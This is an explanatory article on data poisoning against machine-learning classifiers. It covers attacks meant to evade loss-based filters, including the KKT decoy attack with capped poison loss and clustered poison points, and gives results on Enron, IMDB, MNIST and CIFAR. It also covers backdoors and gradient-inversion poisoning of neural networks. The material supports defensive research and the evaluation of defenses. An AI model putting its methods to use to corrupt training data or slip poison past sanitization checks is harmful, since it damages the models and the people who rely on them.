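# Adaptive and Low-Loss Data Poisoning Against Loss-Based Training Defenses

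## Poisoned training data, training loss and attackers who know the defense

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or adds examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. This is possible because developers scrape text and images from the web, buy data from vendors and retrain filters on whatever users send in, without anyone reading it all. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Spammers have since sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam classifier.

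Training loss measures how badly a model fits a training example. Loss-based defenses filter, weight or perturb examples according to this loss, which training already computes. However, attackers can compute losses too. An attacker who expects such a defense can craft low-loss poisons, whose losses lie within or below the range of clean examples, or can include the defense in the calculation that produces the poison.

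### What the loss measures, and why it looks like evidence

A classifier takes an input $x$, say a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its loss on one example, written $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, measures the misfit between the model's output and the label $y$ that came with $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. With the usual choice of loss, cross-entropy, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training searches for the parameters that make the average small:

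$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. Training a neural network takes many passes through the data, called epochs, in small random batches. Each step shifts $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch. Trainers often add a penalty on large parameters, called regularization, which limits how much any one example can change the model.

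Training minimizes the average loss, so the network first learns the pattern that most examples share. If a thousand cat pictures are labeled "cat" and ten are labeled "truck", early training steps mostly reduce the loss on the thousand, and the ten keep a high loss until the network starts to memorize them one by one. *LiNC* (2026), a method for correcting wrong labels, relies on this order.

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves a version of the idea. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an example of class $i$ receives the label $j$, and assume this probability depends only on the class, not on the particular image. If each $T_{ii}$ is larger than every other entry in its row and column, then the network that minimizes the expected loss has a smaller loss on a correctly labeled example than on a wrongly labeled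 one with the same label. The same ordering holds for a network close enough to this one.

That theorem covers accidental errors and assumes they don't depend on the image, which is false when a poisoner chooses which images to corrupt and how. Even with accidental errors, the separation between clean and corrupted examples is imperfect. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, with a tenth of the labels corrupted. For each example, the experimenters measured how far the network's output for the given label exceeded its highest output for any other label, averaged over training. Under ordinary training, the scores of clean and corrupted examples formed distinct groups that overlapped moderately. A network can fit an unusual but correctly labeled picture as badly as a mislabeled one.

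### What the attacker wants

Availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate or delusive poisoning, lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam filled with words from legitimate email. After training on those messages as spam, the filter gives legitimate mail high spam scores and eventually becomes useless to its owner.

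Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs without changing how it classifies the rest. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a poisoned model that misclassifies one particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign but classifies the great majority of other signs correctly.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger pattern. In the street-sign example, the model would misread any stop sign with a certain small patch. The attacker must therefore also control something at test time, because someone has to put the patch on the sign.

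These aims differ in how easily the victim can detect them. Availability poisoning shows up in routine accuracy checks, but only after the victim has paid for the training run. Targeted poisoning and backdoors barely change accuracy. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, conclude that defenders have no real way of noticing these attacks and must use a defense that doesn't depend on knowing whether there is one.

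### What the attacker may change

An attacker can insert new points or perturb existing ones. Inserted points can be anything the input format allows, but the attacker usually controls few of them, so each must have a large effect on the model. Perturbations are small changes to existing points. Sometimes the attacker perturbs all of them, and then each change needs to have only a small effect. Cinà and colleagues find this division in research on availability poisoning, where some papers change a small share of points a lot and others change every point slightly.

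They also doubt that many real attackers could control nearly the whole training set. This doubt seems fair for crowdsourced data, but less so when the "attacker" is the publisher of the data. For example, Goldblum and colleagues mention that a social media company could perturb its users' images before posting them, so that competitors who scrape the images get a useless model.

The attacker's other choice is whether to change the labels. A label-flipping attack assigns wrong labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. A clean-label attack alters only the input, slightly enough that a person would still give it the same label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a group of attacks that change both, and places most backdoors there. Clean-label attacks fit cases where someone else does the labeling. NIST gives the example of malware collections, where anyone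 can submit a file but antivirus software labels it as malicious or benign. The distinction matters for loss-based defenses because a flipped label contradicts its image, which tends to raise the loss, while a clean-label poison contains no such contradiction.

### The attacker's optimization problem

One formula covers all of these attacks:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; A\big(\theta^{*}(\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*}(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, D_c \cup D_p(\delta)} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

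The symbols have these meanings:

- $D_c$ is the set of clean examples that the attacker leaves alone.
- $\delta$ is the attacker's choice of changes, to inputs, labels or both. For inserted points it describes the whole point.
- $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker, for instance "no pixel moves by more than a fixed amount".
- $D_p(\delta)$ is the set of poisoned examples that results from $\delta$.
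- $N$ is the number of examples in the two sets together.
- $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is the training loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with label $y$.
- $\theta^{*}(\delta)$ is the set of parameters that the victim's training arrives at.
- $A$ is the attacker's score for the finished model.

Only $A$ has to change with the attacker's aim. For availability poisoning, $A$ is the average loss on held-out clean data, which the attacker wants to be high. For targeted poisoning, $A$ is minus the loss on the chosen inputs paired with the attacker's labels. The attacker often also subtracts the average loss on clean data, so that the model stays accurate on other inputs and doesn't raise suspicion. A backdoor attack uses the same score as targeted poisoning, computed on inputs that carry the trigger.

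This is a bilevel problem, an optimization whose objective depends on the result of another optimization. To score a candidate $\delta$, the attacker must work out how it would affect the victim's training. Exact methods exist for small models, but Cinà and colleagues note that the standard gradient calculation involves inverting a matrix, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. This is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. Attackers of large networks therefore use approximations, for example by simulating a few steps of training or by crafting the poison against a surrogate model, which they train themselves to stand in for the victim's. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) still starts from a bilevel game between attacker and learner.

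The second half of the formula describes a victim who trains normally on all the data. The basic formulation in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) explicitly assumes that the defender discards no points. A real defender may train differently, in which case the formula predicts the wrong $\theta^{*}$. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) rewrites the inner problem so that training uses only the points that pass a filter. The defender tunes that filter on the full dataset, including the poison, so the attacker's points also affect the cutoff.

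### Three ways to use the loss, and what each takes for granted

A defender can try to filter out poisoned data by removing high-loss points. In Koh and colleagues' version, the defender trains once on all the data, computes each example's loss under that model, discards the highest-loss examples in each class (say, the top 5%) and retrains on the rest. The reasoning is that poison consistent with the clean data cannot change the model much, so effective poison must conflict with the clean data and will therefore have high loss. The last step can fail because the defender measures loss under a model already trained on the poison, and Koh and colleagues found that poisoned points need not have high loss under that model.

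The defender must also decide how much data to discard. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) points out that the attacker may know the share of poisoned data but the defender does not, and that the share may be zero. If the data is clean, a defender who always discards 5% loses good examples, probably the most unusual ones.

A defender can do the reverse and isolate low-loss points. This suits backdoors because a trigger that always accompanies the same label is a shortcut, much easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, observed that the average loss on backdoor examples drops abruptly in the first few epochs, while the loss on clean examples declines steadily. They set aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training and later train the model to unlearn them.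 They argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid this pattern, since a trigger that is hard to learn would weaken the attack or require more poisoned examples. The defense therefore assumes that the model learns any poison strong enough to matter unusually fast. It also depends on timing, because after enough epochs many clean examples have a very low loss too.

A defender who uses both kinds of filter, discarding the examples with the highest loss and isolating those with the lowest, still trains on the examples in between. An attacker who knows the two cutoffs can aim for losses between them.

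The remaining option is to keep every example and use a worst-case objective, as adversarial training does by training on the worst perturbation of each input within a fixed radius. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) argues for using it against poison. If the attacker moved each input by no more than that radius, the original lies within the same radius of the poisoned input, so a model that does well on everything within it also does well on the original. The defender does not have to find the poison, which helps when the attacker has perturbed the entire dataset and a perfect filter would leave nothing to train on.

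The guarantee assumes that labels are correct, that the attacker's changes are small, and that the defender's radius is at least as large as the attacker's. If the defender's radius is too large, the guarantee still holds but is too loose to be of much use. It does not cover flipped labels or inserted points with no clean original nearby.

### The adaptive attacker

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense it will meet. NIST treats it as a case of the white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In practice "full" varies from paper to paper, and results are hard to compare without knowing which of these items the attacker had:

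- The data. Koh and colleagues let the attacker see the clean training set and the test set. A weaker attacker gathers similar data and hopes it is similar enough.
- The architecture, meaning the type and layout of the model.
- The defense, including the rule by which it scores or perturbs examples.
- The hyperparameters, which are the settings the trainer fixes beforehand: learning rate, number of epochs, the share of points to discard, the radius.
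- The random seeds, which determine the network's starting parameters and the order of the batches.

When researchers limit what the attacker knows, they most often withhold the random seeds. Geiping and colleagues give the attacker the architecture, the training protocol and the defense, but not the starting parameters or the sampling of batches, so a poison has to work across many possible training runs. At the other extreme, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes that the batch order is fixed and the attacker knows the parameter values at every training step.

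Koh and colleagues justify assuming a knowledgeable attacker by appealing to security by design, the principle that a system should hold up even if its attackers know how it works. Attackers also have some of this knowledge already, since those who want particular inputs misclassified chose those inputs. Cinà and colleagues object that many threat models in the literature are too generous to the attacker to show how dangerous poisoning is to production systems. In their example, an attacker may know which stop sign a camera will photograph, but not the light and angle of the photograph that the model will eventually receive. Both positions can be right, because generous assumptions exaggerate the danger of an attack but are the proper way to test a defense.

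Most defenses have not been tested that way, and success against attacks that ignore the defense is weak evidence that it works. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) argues that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense that stops every attack on a list may still fail against one that isn't on it.

Geiping and colleagues add a more specific and more damaging reason. Many poisons depend on a surrogate model that imitates the victim's training. Almost any change to that training, even a different learning rate or routine image cropping, makes the imitation less accurate and the poison less effective. A new defense also changes the training, so if the attack fails, it is unclear whether the defense offers real protection or only creates a mismatch that the attacker could quickly fix by retraining the surrogate with the defense switched on. Filters have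 a similar weakness, since an attacker can try to minimize any score used to flag anomalies.

Researchers first used adaptive attacks against defenses for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered at test time to fool a trained model. NIST recounts that one team circumvented 13 published defenses with attacks tailored to them. Poisoning researchers took up adaptive attacks later. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues could list only four poisoning papers with such attacks, and the attacks on backdoor defenses tended to break the same few methods. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) therefore describes knowledge of the defenses' limits as "rather narrow".

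Tests with non-adaptive attacks are still useful because they eliminate defenses that fail even against those attacks, and many real attackers are probably not very sophisticated. An adaptive attack can also be a poor test if it is badly designed. When Geiping and colleagues ran their defense's own procedure as part of crafting the poison, the attack became weaker. Retraining the surrogate with the defense worked better. If they had tried only the first method, their defense would have looked stronger than it was.

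### How researchers keep score

Test accuracy is the share of clean, unseen examples that the model classifies correctly. For availability poisoning, the drop in test accuracy measures the attacker's success. For targeted poisoning and backdoors, the drop mostly comes from the defense, since nearly every defense lowers accuracy somewhat even when the training data contains no poison.

Attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. For a backdoor, researchers can stamp the trigger on thousands of test images and get a stable figure from one model. For targeted poisoning with a single target, each trained model gives only one success or failure, so they must repeat the experiment. Geiping and colleagues average over 20 trials, so one extra success raises the rate by five percentage points. Small differences in such results are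 therefore weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

The poisoned fraction is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Li and colleagues show that four of six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, reach a success rate of nearly 100% with only 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 250 images. Koh and colleagues instead count added points relative to the clean ones, so their 3% means three poisoned points for every hundred clean points.

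The perturbation radius is the largest change allowed to an input, usually measured as the largest change to any pixel. On the common brightness scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 16 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 16 steps. This measure suits faint changes spread over a whole image. It describes a backdoor patch poorly because the patch may replace a few pixels completely, so researchers report the patch's size instead. Papers use $\epsilon$ for both the radius and the poisoned fraction, so "$\epsilon = 0.03$" can mean three added points per hundred in one paper and a change of up to 3% of the brightness range in every pixel in another.

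## Linear classifiers that discard high-loss points

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested loss filtering on some of the simplest models in common use, linear classifiers with two classes. Such a model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. A linear spam filter, for example, has one weight per word. If the labels $y$ are $+1$ and $-1$, the product $y\,\theta^\top x$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the model is surer of it. Koh and colleagues mainly attacked support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss:

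$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$$

The hinge loss is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. It is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. An attacker who knows the data can therefore work out which model a given training set will produce, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network.

The attacks are availability poisoning with inserted points.

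### How the defender filters

The loss filter is one case of a more general procedure with four steps:

1. Collect the clean and poisoned points in one dataset, without knowing which are which.
2. Fit an anomaly detector to that dataset. Its parameters are called $\beta$.
3. Compute a score $s_\beta(x,y)$ for every point and discard the points whose score exceeds a threshold. Each class has its own threshold.
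4. Train the classifier on the remaining points.

Koh and colleagues tried five scores. In the formulas, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the centroids (average points) of the two classes, and $\mu_y$ is the centroid of the point's own class.

- Distance to the class centroid, $\|x-\mu_y\|_2$.
- The slab score, $|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)|$, which counts distance from the centroid only along the line that joins the two centroids.
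- The loss, $s_\beta(x,y)=\ell(\beta;x,y)$, where $\beta$ is a classifier that the defender has trained on the entire dataset. For an SVM this is $\max(0,\,1-y\,\beta^\top x)$.
- The singular value decomposition (SVD) score. SVD finds the few directions that account for most of the data, and the score is the length of the part of $x$ that lies outside them.
- The distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbor in the dataset, for some small $k$.

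Poisoned points can distort the other four scores as well as the loss, because they can shift a centroid, rotate a leading direction or serve as neighbors.

### Why many copies are harder to catch than scattered outliers

A single unusual point has little effect on the average loss over thousands of points. Training can leave it badly fitted, so its loss stays high and the filter removes it. Koh and colleagues therefore put the poisoned points close together. If 3% of the data sits in nearly the same place with the same label, a model that misfits one of those points misfits them all, which noticeably raises the average loss. The model that minimizes the average loss therefore tends to fit the poisoned points, giving them low loss.

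Concentrating the poison in near-identical points also defeats other outlier scores. A point with a hundred near-copies has very close neighbors, so a nearest-neighbor score doesn't flag it. Enough copies also shift the class centroid toward themselves and make their own direction one of the leading ones that SVD finds.

An earlier experiment had shown signs of this. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang let an algorithm place poison anywhere that two distance filters would accept. On images of handwritten digits, it put most of the poison at nearly the same point on the edge of the accepted region. The trained model fitted the poison almost perfectly except when there was very little of it, even though they had not designed the attack to achieve a low loss.

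### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can concentrate the poison on two distinct points, one per class, without weakening the attack. The result holds when the defender trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression (the linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) and the set of accepted points is fixed and convex for each class, so that the average of two accepted points is also accepted. If some collection of accepted poisoned points makes training arrive at parameters $\hat\theta$, then copies of two accepted points can do the same. The total number of copies is at most the number of points in the original collection, though the number of copies may be fractional.

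The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum, the gradients of the points' losses and of the regularization penalty sum to zero. Under hinge loss, a point with a margin below 1 contributes a gradient of $-y\,x$, and a point with a margin above 1 contributes nothing. The proof replaces each contributing poisoned point of one class with the average of those points. The average is also accepted by the defense because the set of accepted points is convex. Its margin is the average of the old margins, so it is still below 1, and the total gradient is unchanged. Repeating this for the other class leaves two distinct poisoned points and the same trained model.

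Logistic regression takes one more step because the pull is $w\,y\,x$, where $w$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The attacker therefore has to use an average weighted by $w$. Because $\log w$ is a concave function of the margin, the attacker never needs more copies than the number of points they replace.

This leaves the attacker far fewer numbers to choose. The Enron spam dataset in these experiments has 4,137 training emails and 5,166 distinct words, so a 3% attack adds 124 emails, and an attacker who chose each one separately would have to set about 640,000 numbers. With two distinct points, the attacker sets only about 10,000, plus how many copies go to each class.

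However, the theorem's conditions don't quite match the defender described above. The accepted region changes when the attacker moves the poisoned points, and for the nearest-neighbor score it isn't convex. The set of possible emails isn't convex either, because the average of two word counts may not be a whole number. In such cases, Koh and colleagues' attacks use the theorem to guide their search, and experiments are needed to show whether they succeed.

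### Writing the filter into the attack

The attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p|\le\epsilon\,|D_c|,\quad D_p\subseteq F_\beta$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on test data, $\epsilon$ is the number of poisoned points per clean point, and $F_\beta$ is the region that the filter accepts. Both $\hat\theta$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the clean and poisoned data together. If every poisoned point stays in $F_\beta$, the defender discards only clean data.

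This is awkward because $F_\beta$ depends on the poison, so the attacker holds $\beta$ fixed, improves the poison within the current region, then refits $\beta$ and repeats.

Koh and colleagues developed three ways to do the improving. The influence attack moves the poison uphill on the test loss. Up to a constant, the slope for a poisoned point $\tilde x$ is

$$-\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 \ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

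From right to left, the factors in the formula give the change in the point's pull when the point moves, the resulting shift in the trained parameters, and the effect of that shift on the test loss. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. After each move, the attacker replaces any point that has left the accepted region with the nearest point inside it and retrains the model. This is slow on large problems. For the IMDB movie reviews, which have 89,527 distinct words, $H$ would have about eight billion entries. Solvers can avoid writing it out, but they still have to solve a linear system involving $H$ at every step.

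The influence attack also handles the loss filter clumsily, because the attacker wants points with a low loss under the defender's final model but doesn't know that model until the poison is finished.

### Decoy parameters

The KKT attack avoids this difficulty by choosing the bad model first. Koh and colleagues call this model's parameters decoy parameters, written here as $\theta_d$. A good decoy has high error on test data and low loss on the clean training data. These goals conflict because test and training data come from the same source, but a model can often get many test points slightly wrong without raising the average training loss much.

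To find a decoy model, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and picks out the test points with the highest loss, which the model is least sure of or already gets wrong. The attacker flips their labels, adds several copies of them to the clean data and trains again to get a candidate decoy. Changing the cutoff for "highest" and the number of copies gives a range of candidates, some more harmful and some easier to reach. The flipped points never enter the defender's dataset, so it doesn't matter that a filter would catch them.

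Next the attacker needs accepted points that make training arrive at $\theta_d$. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, after which the attack is named, are the equations that hold at the minimum of a constrained problem. In this case they say that all the pulls cancel at $\theta_d$. With one poisoned point per class and hinge loss, that means

$$\lambda\,\theta_d+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_d;x_i,y_i)\;-\;\epsilon_+\tilde x_+\;+\;\epsilon_-\tilde x_-\;=\;0$$

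Here $\lambda$ is the regularization strength, $n$ is the number of clean points, and $\tilde x_+$ and $\tilde x_-$ are the two poisoned points. Their copies make up shares $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ that add up to $\epsilon$. The attacker already knows $\theta_d$, so the first two terms are a fixed vector. If the accepted region is convex, then for a given split between $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$, finding the two points that bring the left side closest to zero is a convex problem. The attacker tries several splits and keeps the best. The attacker does not need to retrain the model each time a point moves.

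Knowing the destination also makes it possible to cap the loss of the poison directly:

$$0\;\le\;1-\tilde y\,\theta_d^\top\tilde x\;\le\;\tau$$

If the attack works, the model that the defender trains to compute the scores will be close to $\theta_d$, so a point whose loss under $\theta_d$ is at most $\tau$ will have about the same loss under the defender's model. The attacker can choose $\tau$ by computing the losses of the clean points under $\theta_d$ and staying below the level where the defender would start to discard points. This replaces a constraint on an unknown future model with a flat boundary in input space, which is among the easiest constraints to optimize under.

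The left half of the inequality is there because a hinge-loss point with a margin above 1 has no effect on training. A poisoned point should therefore have some loss, or at least a margin of exactly 1. A small loss is enough, because a hinge-loss point contributes the same gradient whether its loss is 0.1 or 10. A filter can therefore remove every high-loss point without weakening those that remain. In logistic regression, however, a point with a loss of 0.1 has less than a tenth of the maximum weight, so a tight cap on loss makes each poisoned point weaker.

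The poison's share $\epsilon$ of the data limits which decoys the attacker can install. With 3% poison, the combined gradient of the clean loss and the regularization at $\theta_d$ can be no larger than 0.03 times the length of the longest point the filter accepts. This is why the decoy needs a low training loss, and why a loose filter helps the attacker. Lu, Kamath and Yu later used a limit of this kind to derive an easily computed threshold for the share of poison, below which no attack can reach a given set of target parameters.

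The third method, the min-max attack, adapts the algorithm from the 2017 paper. It alternates between finding the accepted point with the highest loss under the current model and updating the model to fit that point better. The points it finds are the poison. The original algorithm does not limit their loss under the defender's final model, so Koh and colleagues added the cap, computed from a decoy. The algorithm still looks for the point with the highest loss under the current model, but only among points that the decoy fits well.

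### What happened on four datasets

The attacker added up to 3% poisoned points, and the defender removed 5% of the points in each class. The experiments used four datasets: MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens), Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), the Enron emails and the IMDB reviews. The attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, but had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7.

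The defender's removal budget can be too small if the poison is all in one class, even though 5% is more than 3%. About 30% of the Enron training emails are spam, so if an attacker labeled all 124 poisoned emails as spam, they would make up about 9% of that class. A defender who discarded 5% of the class would miss almost half of them, even if the score ranked every poisoned email above every clean one. The damage therefore isn't purely a failure of ranking, although ranking is still a weakness because the attacks were designed to keep the poison from being among the discarded points.

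Koh and colleagues found that the filters, including the loss filter, defeated existing attacks designed without defenses in mind. But the new attacks got past the loss filter and others.

A later study allows a rough estimate of how much the filters limit a well-informed attacker. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, plus a fourth, against undefended SVMs. With 3% poison, the best attack raised the error on Enron by over 30 percentage points, compared with the 21 points Koh and colleagues achieved against filters. Filtering may therefore remove roughly a third of the damage, though I would not put much weight on a difference between two separate sets of experiments.

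Suya and colleagues also criticize the earlier evaluations for generating some poisoned points that no real input could produce, which makes an attack look stronger than it is. Enron was still highly vulnerable in their own experiments, which were meant to correct this, so the main conclusion seems to hold even if the exact figures of 24% and 29% are unreliable.

The KKT attack uses the clean training data to compute the pull that the poison must balance, the test data to find a decoy, and the regularization strength and the filter to set up the constraints. In principle, the attacker doesn't need exact knowledge of any of these. Similar emails would give a similar average pull, and an attacker who is unsure of the filter's threshold can choose a lower cap on the loss. But errors add up, and if the defender's model ends up far from the decoy, the cap no longer ensures that the poison has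 low loss under that model.

### Why the digits held

The 2017 paper can explain the result on MNIST-1-7 because it bounds the damage from every possible attack on a given filter. It starts with a defender who uses the true class centroids to compute the distance and slab scores. No real defender knows these centroids, so the paper calls this defender an oracle. The attacker cannot change the oracle's accepted region $F$.

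The bound takes a few steps. With enough data and suitable regularization, the test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training data. That in turn is no larger than the total loss on clean and poisoned data divided by the number of clean points, since losses are never negative. The worst that an attacker can do to this total is therefore an approximate limit on the test loss. And for any parameters $\theta$ at all, the worst case is at most

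$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

A defender can show that a dataset is safe by finding one model that fits the clean data well and has a modest loss on the worst point the filter accepts. The trained model will do at least as well as that one on the whole dataset, wherever the poison is. The min-max algorithm searches for the model that gives the lowest bound on the loss, and the points it collects along the way form an attack that shows how tight the bound is. The argument assumes that the filter doesn't discard important clean points.

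*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* gives an upper bound on test error of 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish with 30% poison, ten times what Koh and colleagues allowed. None of the attacks tested against the oracle filter, which knows the true centroids, raised the error above 4% on either dataset. On IMDB, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite this filter.

The difference comes from the shape of the data. Ones and sevens form two compact groups with a clear gap between them, so a point close enough to its own centroid to pass the filter can't be far on the wrong side of the boundary. The reviews have tens of thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to whether the review is favorable, so clean reviews lie far from their centroid in many directions that don't affect the classification. The filter has to tolerate those distances, which lets an attacker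 place poisoned points just as far away in a direction that harms the classifier.

Suya and colleagues arrive at a similar explanation from theory. They prove that poisoning does little harm to linear models when, along the direction the classifier uses, the classes are far apart and vary little, and the attacker's permitted points span only a small range. They also found that the attacks raised the error on MNIST-1-7 by less than 4 points even without a filter, so the low error on these digits is mostly due to the data being hard to poison and owes little to the filters.

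A low initial error doesn't guarantee this kind of safety. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the clean error fell, but the attacks still added over 30 points of error. The Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, has a higher clean error but was hard to poison.

### Filters that the poison can move

The oracle has a fixed filter, but a real defender has to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data, so the filter depends on that data. With up to 5% poison, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* still found MNIST-1-7 safe under the estimated centroids, with a training loss of at most 0.12. This range includes the 3% poison used in Koh and colleagues' experiments, though the two sets of filters differ, and no certificate from 2017 applies to the loss score. But with 30% poison, the attack raised the test error from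 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

The attack put nearly all of its poison in one spot. This shifted the estimated centroid of one class, which rotated both the line between the two centroids and the slab. The poison could then pass even when it was well beyond the opposite class's centroid, where the original slab would have excluded it. The other filter, which limits the distance from the centroid, was too loose by itself to stop this.

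The loss filter has the same weakness, but here the poison acts directly on the model that computes the scores, not through a centroid or slab. A defender with a small trusted dataset could train the scoring model on that data alone. The accepted region would then be fixed, and for a linear classifier with hinge loss it would be convex, so the 2017 method could in principle bound the damage. An attacker could still place poison inside the region but could no longer change its shape. Defenders of regression models have instead tried repeating the scoring and refitting until the selection stops changing, but the scores still come from data that may contain poison.

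### Stronger regularization can backfire

Koh and colleagues found that increasing regularization, a possible remedy, can make the filters less effective in some cases. This is probably because a strongly regularized model can't fit even the clean data closely, so clean losses rise and a poisoned point with a moderate loss no longer stands out.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, give a more favorable account. They object that attack evaluations usually fix the regularization strength in advance, whereas a sensible defender would choose it based on results. In their version, the defender tunes it on a small trusted set, and the attacker includes this tuning in the bilevel problem. The chosen strength rose as the attacker added more poison, which weakened the attack. Fixed values did worse because the model lost accuracy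 on clean data if the value was too high and was easy to poison if it was too low.

The two findings are compatible. Koh and colleagues studied regularization combined with a filter, against an attack designed to evade that filter, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say the threat models are too different for a direct comparison. The later paper shows that regularization can help if the defender has some clean data to tune it on. A defender who increases regularization without such data, to supplement a loss filter, may make the attack easier.

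### Does this carry over to neural networks?

Most of the mathematics for linear classifiers doesn't carry over to neural networks. The two-point theorem relies on a linear margin, and the certificates rely on a convex loss. In a neural network, the gradients of the clean and poisoned points can cancel at many parameter settings, so an attacker who makes them cancel at a decoy setting can't be sure that training will reach it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* warns that an attacker might steer the training of a non-convex model into a bad local minimum, which its bounds can't rule out.

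In practice, neural networks have been harder to ruin with a small amount of inserted data. Lu and colleagues describe existing availability attacks as relatively ineffective against modern architectures. Gradient matching does succeed on networks, but it aims only to change the prediction for chosen images, which is a smaller task. The strongest counterevidence is in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025), where 1% poison reduced a network to random guessing.

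The idea comes from distributed training, where many machines each send in a gradient, the vector used to update the model's parameters. A malicious machine can send any vector, and researchers have known for years that this can destroy a model. Someone who contributes only images has much less freedom. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the network in the main experiments has 1.6 million parameters, so most malicious gradients don't correspond to any image.

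Bouaziz and colleagues tested an attack that runs at every training step. The attacker reads the current parameters, computes a malicious gradient from a separate sample of similar data, optimizes a few images until their gradients approximate it, and adds those images to the next batch. The researchers tried three malicious gradients. Gradient ascent tries to reverse the direction of training, and the orthogonal attack tries to push it sideways. The third, called Little is Enough, shifts the average clean gradient by a multiple of the normal spread in each coordinate. The shift is limited so that the result doesn't look like an outlier, which is similar to capping the loss.

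When the attacker could send gradients directly, all three attacks cut accuracy to about 10%, chance level for ten classes, with only a 1% share. With images, only Little is Enough did serious damage at 1%. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where the size of each step scales with the size of the gradient, three of four training runs diverged.

The attack did not ruin the same network when it was trained with Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales its steps. With 1% poison, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20%, it was still 62.1%, though training took 22 epochs to get there, compared with 4 for clean training. The longer training raises computing costs, but the model remains usable. A small vision transformer, a more recent type of network, did break down under Adam, but only with larger shares of poison.

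The only filter in the experiments was Multi-Krum, which averages the gradients that lie close to many others and discards the rest. It resembles the nearest-neighbor score more than the loss score, and no experiment used a loss filter. Multi-Krum was set to tolerate 10% malicious gradients. It accepted 92% of the Little is Enough poisons when they made up 1% of the batch and 91% when they made up 5%. At 5%, the attack drastically reduced accuracy. Poisons that passed the filter did not always succeed, however, and overall the networks were more robust with Multi-Krum than without it.

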